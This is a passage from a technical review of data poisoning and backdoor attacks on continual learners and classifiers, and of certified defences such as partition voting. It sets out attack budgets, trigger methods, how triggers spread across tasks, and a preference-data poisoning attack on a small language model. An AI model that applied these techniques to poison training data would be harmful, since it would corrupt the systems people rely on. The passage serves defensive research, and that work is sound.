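Hu and Duan tested both defences on image classifiers. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they trained only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained vision transformer that turns each image into 768 numbers. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. They shuffled each dataset's 50,000 training images and divided them into 100 tasks of 500.

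They compared their defences with two standard methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and iCaRL. EWC is a regularisation method close to the one Zhao and colleagues found best for clean data. iCaRL is a replay method, which in this comparison stored 5 images per class for CIFAR-100 and 10 for CIFAR-10.

In the first experiment, the attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks with a shift. The defender raised an alarm whenever the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five, which caught all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defender's model stayed close in accuracy to one trained without an attack, while EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. iCaRL did better than EWC because its stored clean images limited the model's drift. Hu and Duan show the accuracies only as graphs. The accuracy curve on CIFAR-100 gave little sign of an attack, so a defender watching only accuracy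 could have missed it.

Detection was easy in two respects. The tasks were random portions of one dataset, so the detector never had to distinguish poison from a legitimate change of task, as it would in Split CIFAR-10. The poison was also large. On CIFAR-100 the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image in a poisoned task, for a total squared size of 38.4 million, compared with a budget of 2,000 in the noise experiment. Since "infrequent" describes what happens as T grows, 10 poisoned tasks out of 100 could equally be the start of a frequent attack.

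In the noise experiment, the attacker could poison every task of CIFAR-100. The defence built for this case learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC. iCaRL, the replay method, had come second under rare shifts but came last under constant noise. Hu and Duan attribute its last place to its lack of a regularisation term, which left it more sensitive to carefully placed noise. Because the ranking changed with the type of attack, a defender who doesn't know the type can't rank these methods in advance. The new defence also outperformed the H_t designed for clean data in a smaller simulation with 8 weights, 10 tasks and 500 repetitions.

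### If the attacker wants only one class

Hu and Duan assume an attacker who tries to raise the total error, but their guarantees for linear regression also limit an attacker who targets a particular input. The guarantees bound the distance between the learned weights and the correct ones. If that distance tends to zero, the prediction for any fixed input, including the attacker's target, tends to the correct one.

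This protection may come too late for a classifier. After a limited number of tasks, a small error in the weights can push one image, or one class that lies close to another, across the decision boundary. A targeted attacker may therefore need to move the model much less than the attacker in these experiments did, and the task-to-task check is less likely to detect a smaller movement. The linear-regression guarantees also assume that the attacker does not change the inputs, so they do not cover backdoor attacks on continual learners, which require planting a trigger.

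## How far a fixed budget of protective samples stretches

The theorems so far do not cover protective samples. This section's calculations illustrate how protection weakens when a fixed number of these samples is spread over every possible target. The calculations rest on simple assumptions about how protection works, which may not hold for a real model.

### Matching the attacker in every class

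The attacker in Umer and Polikar poisons 1% of one task's images, which is 100 images in Split CIFAR-10. Suppose the defender wants one protective image in the attacked class for each poisoned image. A defender who knew the class would need 100 protective images, but one who doesn't know it needs 100 in each of the ten classes, or 1,000 in total.

| | Split CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
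| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Training images per task | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned images (1% of one task) | 100 | 50 |
| Protective images to match them in every class | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of all training images | 2% | 10% |
| Protective images per class if the defender has only as many as the attacker | 10 | 0.5 |

The share in the fifth row is the poisoning budget η multiplied by the number of classes per task, so it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025) splits Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20, so matching a 1% attack there would take 20% of the data. For every image the attacker adds, the defender must add as many as there are classes, which means ten on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100.

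The calculation assumes that one protective image offsets one poisoned image, but a neural network doesn't simply count the images for and against a label. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one carefully made poisoned image in their easiest setting, and a defender might need many ordinary images to offset it. A well-chosen protective image might offset several crude poisoned ones. The calculation also assumes that protective images work against a trigger the defender has never seen.

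### Which unknowns multiply the cost

A defender who doesn't know the false label does not necessarily need more protective samples. An image of an airplane with a white square, labeled "airplane", trains the model to score "airplane" above all nine wrong labels. If each pair of a true class and a false label needed its own samples, Split CIFAR-10 would need 9,000 protective images instead of 1,000. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 such pairs and would need 495,000 images, nearly ten times the size of its training set.

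A defender who doesn't know when the poison will arrive may have to train on more protective samples. The totals in the table count each class once, when the model first learns it. If later training wears the protection away, the defender has to renew it in every task for all the classes learned so far. On Split CIFAR-10, the model has learned two classes after the first task, four after the second and ten after the fifth. Adding these up over the five tasks gives 30 rounds of protecting a single class, which take 3,000 protective images. On CIFAR-100 the figure is 27,500 images, more than half the size of the dataset. The defender can reuse the same images but has to store them.

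An unknown trigger could multiply the number of protective images needed much further. If each image worked only against the exact pattern it carried, a defender with 20 candidate patterns would need 20,000 images on Split CIFAR-10, and an attacker could still use a pattern outside those 20.

### A fixed memory shared by more and more classes

Replay methods already face a version of this problem, because many of them divide a fixed memory among all the classes learned so far. On CIFAR-100, *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) stores up to 2,000 images, which allows 200 per class after ten classes, 40 after fifty and 20 after a hundred. On ImageNet, it stores up to 20,000 images for 1,000 classes, which is also 20 per class.

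An attacker who can poison 1% of one task always has 50 images. While the model learns the fifth task, the memory holds 50 images of each of the 40 earlier classes. From the sixth task on, the poisoned images outnumber the stored images of any one earlier class, and during the tenth, the memory holds only about 22 images per class. Attacking an old class during a late task therefore looks attractive.

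The stored images don't teach the model how to handle a trigger. If the defender gave a tenth of the 2,000-image memory to protective images, each of the 100 classes would have two by the end of training. Keeping 50 per class in addition to the 2,000 ordinary images would require a memory of 7,000 images.

iCaRL's way of choosing images may cause a further difficulty. It picks them one at a time so that their average internal description stays close to the average for the class, and when it needs space it deletes the most recent picks first. An image with an odd pattern may lie far from that average. If so, iCaRL would probably pick it late, if at all, and delete it early. A defender would do better to store protective images separately.

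### Dividing the samples as a game

So far every class has received the same number of samples. That may be wasteful if some classes matter more than others. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign is more dangerous than one that misreads a parking sign.

Economists and political scientists have studied the same choice in protecting buildings and cities from terrorists. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyses a defender who divides resources among several sites without knowing which ones the attacker values most. The attacker then picks one site to attack. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considers a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

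In a small example of the game, the defender divides 20 protective samples between two classes, and the attacker sees the division before choosing which class to attack. An attack on a class with s protective samples succeeds with probability exp(−s/10). The defender loses 3 if an attack on the first class succeeds and 1 if an attack on the second succeeds, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

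| Samples in the first class | Samples in the second class | Expected loss if the first is attacked | Expected loss if the second is attacked | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15.5 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last row is the best the defender can do. As long as one class offers the attacker more than the other, moving samples to it lowers the worst loss, so the defender stops when the two are equal. That happens when

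3 exp(−s₁/10) = exp(−s₂/10), with s₁ + s₂ = 20.

The first class then gets 10 ln 3, or about 11, more samples than the second. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that when the defender moves first, minimizing the attacker's best payoff in this way is optimal even if the two sides value the targets differently.

A defender who knew that the attacker would choose the first class could put all 20 samples there, for an expected loss of 0.41. Without that knowledge, the expected loss rises to 0.64. To reduce it to 0.41 whichever class the attacker chose, the defender would need 29 samples, nine more than the budget.

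A defender with fewer than about 11 samples should give them all to the first class, because the attacker would still prefer to target it. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson likewise find that leaving a site undefended is sometimes optimal. They also find that protection can do harm even when it uses up no resources. Suppose the attacker gains 2 from class A and 1 from class B, while the defender loses 1 on A and 3 on B. With no protection, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 1. Ten protective samples for A cut the attacker's expected gain there to 0.74, so the attacker switches to B and the defender loses 3.

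The benefit of knowing the target grows with the number of classes. If ten classes each have a value of 1, the defender can place two of the 20 samples in each class, and an attack succeeds 82% of the time. With a hundred such classes, it succeeds 98% of the time. A defender who knew the target would hold the success rate to 14% in both cases.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an earlier report on the same model, considers a defender who can buy any amount of protection but must pay for it. As the number of equally attractive sites grows, each one becomes less likely to be attacked but costs the same to protect, so eventually it is best to protect none of them. If one site is more likely to be attacked than the rest, the defender should act almost as if it were the only one. For a defender of a model with a thousand classes, information about which ones an attacker would want may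 therefore be worth more than extra samples. Classes may also differ in how easily an attack on them succeeds, which would change the best division of samples in a similar way.

### When to spread and when to concentrate

Under the exponential formula, each sample helps less than the one before. The first ten samples in a class cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 37%, and the next ten cut it only to 14%. This favours spreading samples across classes, since a class with few samples gains more from the next one than an equally valuable class with many.

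It also means that the defender gains nothing from secrecy. If the defender put all 20 samples into one of the two classes at random, and the attacker knew the odds but not the outcome, the lowest possible expected loss would be 0.85, reached by choosing the first class 83% of the time. The best open division has an expected loss of 0.64. In Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model, the defender also prefers the attacker to see the allocation.

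This advice reverses when protection has a threshold. Suppose 20 samples protect a class completely and fewer do nothing. An even split then protects neither class, and the worst loss is 3. If the defender openly protects the first class, the attacker targets the second and the loss is 1. But if the defender secretly protects the first class with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, the expected loss is 0.75 whichever class the attacker targets. Bier gives the example of air marshals, who cannot be divided among flights, so the authorities keep secret which flights have one. A defender with 50 images for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 likewise cannot cover every class, and also benefits from keeping its choice secret.

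Hausken's *Choosing what to protect*, a later paper with the same title, criticises the earlier model for leaving out how much effort the attacker makes. Its own attacks succeed with a probability that depends on both sides' resources and on the "contest intensity". A common formula of this kind gives an attack with a poisoned images, against s protective ones, a success rate of

aᵐ / (aᵐ + sᵐ),

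where m is the intensity. If m is 1, there are diminishing returns. If m is large, there is something close to a threshold at s = a. The table applies this to Split CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned images in one class and 100 protective images in total.

| How the defender uses 100 images | Attack success, m = 1 | Attack success, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in every class | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| All in one class, chosen at random in secret | 95% | 95% |

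Spreading the samples works better in the first case and concentrating them works better in the second, but neither gives much protection. Even with the 1,000 images needed for parity in every class, the attack would still succeed 50% of the time for any m. With 2,000 images, it would succeed 33% of the time if m is 1 and 3% of the time if m is 5.

Experiments have to determine which shape real protective samples follow. Enlarging a replay memory brings diminishing returns in ordinary accuracy. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) varied the memory of several methods on CIFAR-100 from 100 to 10,000 images and found that accuracy almost stopped improving above 4,000, or 40 per class. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), an earlier survey, found that storing more than 20 images per class improved accuracy little for the extra memory. These results are weak evidence about protection, because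 remembering old classes is a different task from resisting poison.

Somewhat closer evidence comes from attacks that alter the input after training. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* argues that training a continual learner on such altered inputs is less effective when it has too little old data. In one of its tests on Split CIFAR-10, its method resisted 17% of attacks with a memory of 200 images and 26% with 5,120. These two sizes are not enough to tell whether there is a threshold between them.

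Secrecy is easier to keep here than in airport security, because the attacker has to plant the poison before training and the defender can choose the protected class at random afterwards. In continual learning, however, an attacker who can query the model between tasks could try a trigger on each class to see which ones resist it, so the defender would have to choose again for every task. Random selection also only improves the odds. If one class in ten is protected, the attacker will still target an unprotected class nine times out of ten.

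### Protection that carries over between classes

All these sums assume that a protective airplane does nothing for trucks. If the model instead learns from it to ignore the trigger on any object, one sample can serve many classes. Suppose each sample gives every other class a tenth of the protection it gives its own. On CIFAR-100, a class with s samples of its own then gets the equivalent of

s + 99 × s/10 = 10.9s,

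because the other 99 classes contribute as well. Parity in every class takes about 460 images instead of 5,000. On Split CIFAR-10 the saving is smaller, from 1,000 to about 530, because there are fewer other classes to contribute. With complete carry-over, the defender needs no more images than the attacker.

Powell's 2007 paper also distinguishes guarding separate sites from spending on border defence or intelligence, which protects every site if it works. For training data, the nearest equivalent to a border is a check on every contributor or every image before training. Bier also recommends measures that make any attack more costly, because a defender with many valuable sites has little hope of guarding each one.

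Some evidence suggests that protection against some types of attack can carry over to others. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) trains a defence on a few examples of each new way of altering test inputs. The defence's performance levels off as the number of attacks grows, which the paper interprets as a sign that it could keep working after training on enough of them. The paper doesn't cover poisoning, though, and protection that carries over between attacks may not carry over between classes. The decoy pattern in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* relies on another kind of carry-over, from a visible pattern that the defender chose to a hidden one that the attacker chose.

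Carry-over can also be harmful. If the defender adds a white square only to airplanes, always with the label "airplane", the model may learn to classify anything with a white square as an airplane, and the defender will have planted a backdoor. Adding the square to every class in equal numbers avoids this because the square then doesn't help predict the label. This reason for spreading protective samples is separate from diminishing returns, and it applies even if the defender knows which class the attacker will choose.

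## Guarantees from voting that hold for every target

A fixed number of protective samples gives each class less protection as the number of classes grows. Training many models and taking a vote over their predictions avoids this problem. The best-known version, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020), produces a certificate for any input, whatever its class and whatever the poison looks like.

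### How the vote works

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on each new input.
4. The class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The rule in the first step depends only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in the file, an attacker could insert one example at the top and move all the others to different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a model trained on the same part always casts the same vote. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

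An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two.

Suppose a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 images each and trains one model on each part. For a certain photograph, 120 models vote for airplane and 80 for frog. The other 50 votes are spread over the remaining eight classes, none of which gets more than 12. "Airplane" comes before "frog" in the list of classes.

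| Poisoned images | Votes for airplane | Votes for frog | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | Airplane |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | Airplane, by the tie rule |
| 21 | 99 | 101 | Frog |

The certificate for this photograph is therefore 20. If the votes were the other way round, with 120 for frog and 80 for airplane, the tie after 20 changes would go to airplane, so the certificate would be only 19. In general it is

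(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − e) / 2, rounded down,

where e is 1 if the rival comes earlier in the list and 0 if it comes later. The defender works this out for every rival and takes the smallest result. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. A certificate of 20 thus covers 20 added images but only ten altered ones.

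The votes also show how hard it would be to obtain a particular false label. "Ship" starts with at most 12 votes and comes after both "airplane" and "frog" in the list. To have the photograph labelled "ship", the attacker would have to overtake both classes, which takes at least 60 changes.

### Why the defender need not guess

The defender trains the 250 models once and can then compute a certificate for any input from their votes. Even an attacker who knew the input, the hash function and the random seeds in advance would need 21 poisoned images to change the label in the example. Covering another class takes no extra samples. The majority vote behind Hanneke and colleagues' optimal guarantee works the same way.

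The defender never sees the clean training set, but doesn't need it to compute the certificate. If the votes from the received data give an input a certificate of 20, the ensemble would give that input the same label after training on any set within 20 insertions and deletions of the received data. The clean set is one of these if the attacker made no more than 20 changes. Poison can still shrink a certificate. Ten poisoned images could narrow the gap in the example from 40 votes to 20, which would halve the certificate.

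The same argument works in continual learning if each of the k models learns only from its own part of every task and keeps its own replay memory. A poisoned example in any task then reaches only one model. The certificate covers old tasks as well as new ones, but it has to count the poison from all tasks together. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) also describes a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which trains the models on data from different periods and gives guarantees against attackers who started too late or did not continue for long enough.

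### What the vote costs

Each model is trained on only 1/k of the data. With 250 parts, that is about 20 images per class on CIFAR-10. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, these models had an average accuracy of 35%, and their vote had an accuracy of 56%. The vote's accuracy was 70% with 50 parts and 45% with 1,000 parts. An ordinary network trained on all 50,000 images is more than 90% accurate.

Using fewer parts improves accuracy but limits the certificates, which can't exceed half the number of parts. Covering 500 added images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, would take at least 1,000 parts and a unanimous vote. With 1,000 parts, the individual models were right only 23% of the time.

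Easier tasks allow much larger certificates. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a vote among 1,200 models, each trained on about 50 images, reached 96% accuracy. For at least half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct after any 448 insertions or deletions, or about 0.75% of the training set.

Tasks with many classes are harder. GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, has 39,209 training images in 43 classes. Splitting them into 100 parts instead of 50 left each model with about nine images per class and cut the vote's accuracy from 89% to 56%. Evening out the brightness of the images beforehand helped much more with 100 parts than with 50. Levine and Feizi suggest that with so few images, many models had no training examples of some signs in certain lighting.

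Splitting the training data should reduce accuracy most on rare classes. If a class has 100 images and the data is split into 250 parts, about two thirds of the models get no image of that class and cannot learn to vote for it. Even if all the others recognised it, it would get only about 83 votes. If the other 167 models mostly chose the same similar-looking class, the vote would be wrong even without poison. Average accuracy would hardly show this, because rare classes make up so little of the test set.

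DPA need not take much more computing time than a single model, because its models can be smaller. Wang and Feizi tested it on 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one. Classifying the 50,000 test images took two minutes instead of 15 seconds. But with 16 parts, no certificate can exceed eight images.

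### Getting more out of the same votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and one poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models. But some of those models already vote for the runner-up, so changing them cannot narrow the winning label's lead. Accounting for this makes the certificates larger.

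*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which every model chooses between the two classes that got the most votes in the first. Suppose that 35 of the 50 models that voted for other classes in the example prefer "airplane" to "frog". "Airplane" then wins the run-off 155 to 95, and the certificate rises from 20 to 30. The attacker could also try to keep "airplane" out of the run-off or get a third class into it, but in this example either would take more poison.

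The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly and certified against a given number of insertions or deletions.

| Method | Year | Parts | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 2020 | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite Aggregation | 2022 | 50 | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| DPA with run-off and 32 models per part | 2023 | 50 | 61.5% | 47.6% | 0% |
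| DPA | 2020 | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 2022 | 250 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 2023 | 250 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 20.5% |

Even the last column corresponds to a budget of only 0.1%. The best result for 20 images, 47.6% certified, used 32 models per part, and the same method with 16 certified only 27.5%. That gap is a little odd, because the same doubling on the traffic signs made a difference of less than half a percentage point.

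### Results from 2026

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) still describe voting over separate parts as the state of the art in certified defence against general poisoning. Their own advance applies to attackers who can change labels but not images. Defenders can do much better against such attackers, because every model can safely learn from all the images and only the labels need to be split between models. Levine and Feizi had already used this in 2020 to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

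The usual certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many label changes each model can withstand. If an attacker has to change five votes and each takes three label changes, the attack needs 15. With this method, ten models certified half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against 219 label changes, while 1,000 models of the same type certified half against only 173. Both figures are below the 392 from 2020, which came from a different type of model, but they show that splitting the data among more models is not always better. A single model, with no voting, still certified some images against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't cover an attacker who adds white squares to training images.

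Splitting the training data reduces accuracy more when labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that splitting the labels into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%. Adding guessed labels to the unlabelled papers raised it to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the limit was about ten parts, and almost no predictions had a certificate against even one change.

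Voting can also help where no certificate applies. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker altered 10% of the preference data for a small language model, OLMo-1B, to make it bring up a chosen subject. When the data is split into 20 parts, one per model, that much poison can reach every model. Yet when the models voted on each word or word fragment, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 1.5% for Trump and from 24% to 1.6% for Starbucks. The researchers used an existing attack, and one designed to beat the vote might do better.

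### How much poison any defence can tolerate

Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a certain input accurately. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With N = 50,000 and n = 200, the limit would be on the order of 250.

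They prove this for a few simple kinds of problem. One has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, much like the rare points in the example for Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound. A learner needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input, and an attacker who can replace about N/m examples can replace every copy of that input.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. If a model needs n examples to vote accurately, the N training examples can be split into N/n parts. A learner that needs less data would allow more parts and so make a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically distorted copies of the images, a standard way to get more out of little data. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, which allowed twice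 as many parts and roughly doubled the certificates. On the traffic signs, the certificates more than tripled.

The limit differs from input to input, so an attacker who can choose any input can pick one with a low limit. If a class makes up one in 1,000 training examples, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to get one from that class. In a training set of 50,000, the limit is then about 50, the number of examples in the class. Rare classes would therefore be a weak point for every defence that relies on the training data alone.

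### How many inputs one poisoned set can affect

The percentages in the table, like the adversarial risk, assume that the attacker can choose a new poisoned training set for every test image, whereas a real attacker has to choose one for all of them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) criticises the Lethal Dose Conjecture for the same assumption, because poison that changes one prediction may not affect another. The conjecture may therefore overestimate what attackers can do when they want errors on many inputs.

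Suppose three models vote on three photographs, and each model is wrong about a different one. Every photograph gets its correct label by two votes to one. An attacker with one poisoned image can change any one of these labels by corrupting one of the two models that were right, so no photograph has a certificate. But the corrupted model was already wrong about one photograph, and the other two models still outvote it there. One poisoned image can therefore change at most two of the three labels.

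A collective certificate gives an upper bound on how many predictions in a set poisoning can change at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute one in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* by searching for the group of corrupted models that would change the most predictions. An exact search quickly becomes too slow, so they divide the test images into batches, find the worst case for each and add up the results. The total is still a valid bound, though slightly pessimistic.

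On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and ten insertions or deletions, adding up single-input certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000, while the collective certificate guaranteed 5,113. The gain is modest, presumably because many images depend on the same models.

The certificate a defender needs depends on the attacker's goal. If the target is a single photograph, a collective certificate doesn't help, because the prediction for that photograph may be among those that change. If the attacker wants the model to misclassify airplanes in general, the defender could compute a collective certificate for the airplanes in the test set. The defender could repeat this for all ten classes without further training or guessing which class the attacker is targeting.

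### A stable label can still be wrong

Because a certificate shows only that a label is stable, a classifier that always gives the same answer would have an unlimited certificate for every prediction, right or wrong. The shares in the table count only correct predictions, which the researchers could identify using known labels, but a defender has no known label for a new input.

The method in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* guarantees correct labels, assuming that some classifier in a known class makes no errors on clean data. If the attacker has changed at most a fraction η of the training set, this perfect classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the received data. The learner considers every classifier in the class that stays within this limit. If they all give a new input the same label, that label must be correct, because the perfect classifier is one of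 them.

For example, suppose each classifier places a cut-off on a line, and the training data are 1,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with every point above 0.5 labelled "yes". If the attacker changed at most ten labels, the true cut-off lies between about 0.49 and 0.51. An input at 0.7 is therefore certainly a "yes", but an input at 0.505 gets no guarantee. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee correct labels for a larger set of inputs than this method does. For a large neural network, however, the method would guarantee nothing, because a class that can fit any labels always contains a classifier that agrees with the data and gives the new input a different label.

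### Triggers added at test time

A certificate from voting also covers backdoors, because an image with a trigger, such as an airplane with a white square in the corner, is just another input. The models vote on it, and the gap in votes between the top two classes shows how much poison it would take to change the predicted label. Wang and Feizi add the condition that the trigger must not work without poison, since models trained on clean data may also misclassify a stop sign if a sticker hides most of it.

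The certificate for the original photograph does not apply to the version with the square, since the models may vote differently on the two. The shares in the table come from ordinary test images, so they don't show how many images would keep a certificate after an attacker added a trigger. The white-square attack on CIFAR-10 also uses more poisoned images than a certificate can cover. It uses a few hundred, and with 250 parts no certificate covers more than 125.

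## Experiments in which poison in one task or class harms another

An attacker can harm a model's performance on one task or class by poisoning the data for another, and experiments on continual learners, image classifiers and language models have measured how well this works. A defender who cannot check all the training data can therefore miss the poison. For example, if they check only the images labelled "airplane", or only the task in which the model learns to recognise airplanes, they can miss poison elsewhere that makes the model misclassify airplanes.

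### Poison in the last task, errors on the first

Umer and Polikar trained several continual learners on five tasks and poisoned 1% of the last task's data to attack the first task. In one set of experiments, every task used all ten MNIST digits, rotated by a different angle for each task. The poisoned digits carried a faint trigger and the label "0". After training, they added the trigger to all of the first task's test digits except the zeros. The table shows the accuracy on that task, with results for the attacked models averaged over ten runs.

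| Learner | Type | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Regularisation | 88% | 10% |
| Online EWC | Regularisation | 87% | 11% |
| Synaptic intelligence | Regularisation | 88% | 14% |
| Deep generative replay | Replay | 95% | 11% |
| Deep generative replay with distillation | Replay | 97% | 11% |

The remaining accuracy is about what a model would get by always answering "0". On the other four tasks, accuracy changed by two points at most. The test images for those tasks had no trigger, so this shows that ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, but not that the backdoor was confined to the first task.

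On Split CIFAR-10, they attacked only the two replay learners, in the domain-incremental setting, where the model answers only "first class" or "second class". Accuracy on the task with airplanes and cars fell from 81% to 40% for one learner and from 80% to 34% for the other, while accuracy on the remaining tasks changed by at most three points. These figures understate the attack's effect because only the cars carried the trigger. The two learners gave the false label to 99% and 100% of the cars, so nearly all the remaining accuracy came from the unaltered airplanes.

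The attacker only had to add falsely labelled images to the last task and later put the trigger on test images, and did not need access to the model. Images from the last task were enough against the regularisation methods, but against replay the attacker also needed images from the attacked task, which were hidden among the new data. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, explain that replay keeps showing the model examples of the old classes, which protects it against an attacker who does not account for replay. A defender might notice cars among the ships and trucks, but would find it harder to spot a digit with the wrong rotation.

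They did not attack Split CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting, because generative replay performs poorly there even without an attack. Their results therefore do not cover the running example, in which a model classifies an airplane as a frog. The class-incremental attack worked on rotated digits, where each task added ten new classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 73% to 8% for one replay learner and from 80% to 10% for the other.

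### Poison spreads forward more easily than backward

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 learners across all three continual-learning settings. The attacker knew only the data of the task being poisoned. Most experiments used ten tasks made from MNIST, each with the digits' pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The researchers poisoned either the first task or the last, then added the trigger to test images from all ten.

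Poisoning the first task did more damage than poisoning the last. When they poisoned 5% of the first task, a model trained with deep generative replay got nearly every triggered image wrong in all the later tasks. When they poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. Their explanation is that a model attacked late has already learned to recognise the old digits, and this knowledge competes with the trigger. If the attack comes early, the model learns the trigger first, and the methods that prevent forgetting then help preserve the trigger.

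Replay can even copy the trigger into clean classes. In a test on Split MNIST, Zhong and colleagues poisoned only the task with the digits 0 and 1. During the third task, the generative model was producing imitation 2s and 3s with the trigger, although the real 2s and 3s were clean. A defender who inspected only the incoming 2s and 3s would have found no poison.

On this benchmark, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks fell to 14% when only 0.1% of the first task was poisoned, or 60 images out of 60,000. Spreading the poison over several tasks also helped the attacker. Poisoning 1% of the second, fifth and eighth tasks did about as much damage as poisoning 5% of a single task, and sometimes more.

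Keeping tasks apart gave the best protection. In the task-incremental setting, the poison harmed XdG much less than the other learners tested, because XdG gives each task its own largely separate part of the network.

The shuffled digits may make the attack look stronger than it is. If the researchers added the trigger after the shuffling, it was almost the only pattern all ten tasks shared. On Split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the poison still spread between tasks, but less strongly. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners, which do badly on these datasets anyway, forgot the backdoor along with much else. They measured only how often the model was wrong, so their results do not show whether an attacker could choose which wrong label the model gives in a task that was not poisoned.

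### Damage without a trigger

Pawlak and colleagues study an attacker who sees the data of one task but never the model. The attacker uses no trigger or false labels, and only corrupts the training images, for example by blurring them. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted all the images of one class in the third task of Split CIFAR-10. They did this for a model that learned the tasks in order with learning without forgetting (LwF), a regularisation method, and for a model that learned all ten classes together. The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points.

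| Training | First two tasks | Poisoned task | Last two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes together | +0.4 | −47.4 | +0.3 |
| One task after another | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 |

Poisoning harmed only the attacked task when the model learned all the tasks together, but it harmed the other tasks more than the attacked one when the model learned them in sequence. Corrupting both classes of the third task, instead of just one, did much less harm to the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the first two tasks and rose slightly on the last two. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that when only one class is blurred, the model can separate the two classes by detecting blur, so it learns little about the objects themselves, and what it does learn is of little use for later tasks.

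The defender in this setting would normally hold back part of each task's data to measure accuracy. That part is also corrupted, so the model appears to have learned the task reasonably well. Without the old data, the defender also can't see the harm to earlier tasks.

Increasing regularisation tenfold reduced the damage to later tasks by about two fifths but more than doubled the damage to earlier ones. A defender who doesn't know which tasks the attacker is targeting therefore has no setting that is safe for all of them.

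This attack lowers accuracy in general and gives the attacker no control over which inputs fail or how. The attacker must also corrupt nearly all of a class's images. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of a task's classes did much less harm than corrupting all of them. Learners that store old examples resist the attack better, because their training is closer to learning all the tasks together. But Pawlak and colleagues point out that their set-up guarantees the stored examples are clean, which a real defender could not assume.

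### Why some backdoors fade

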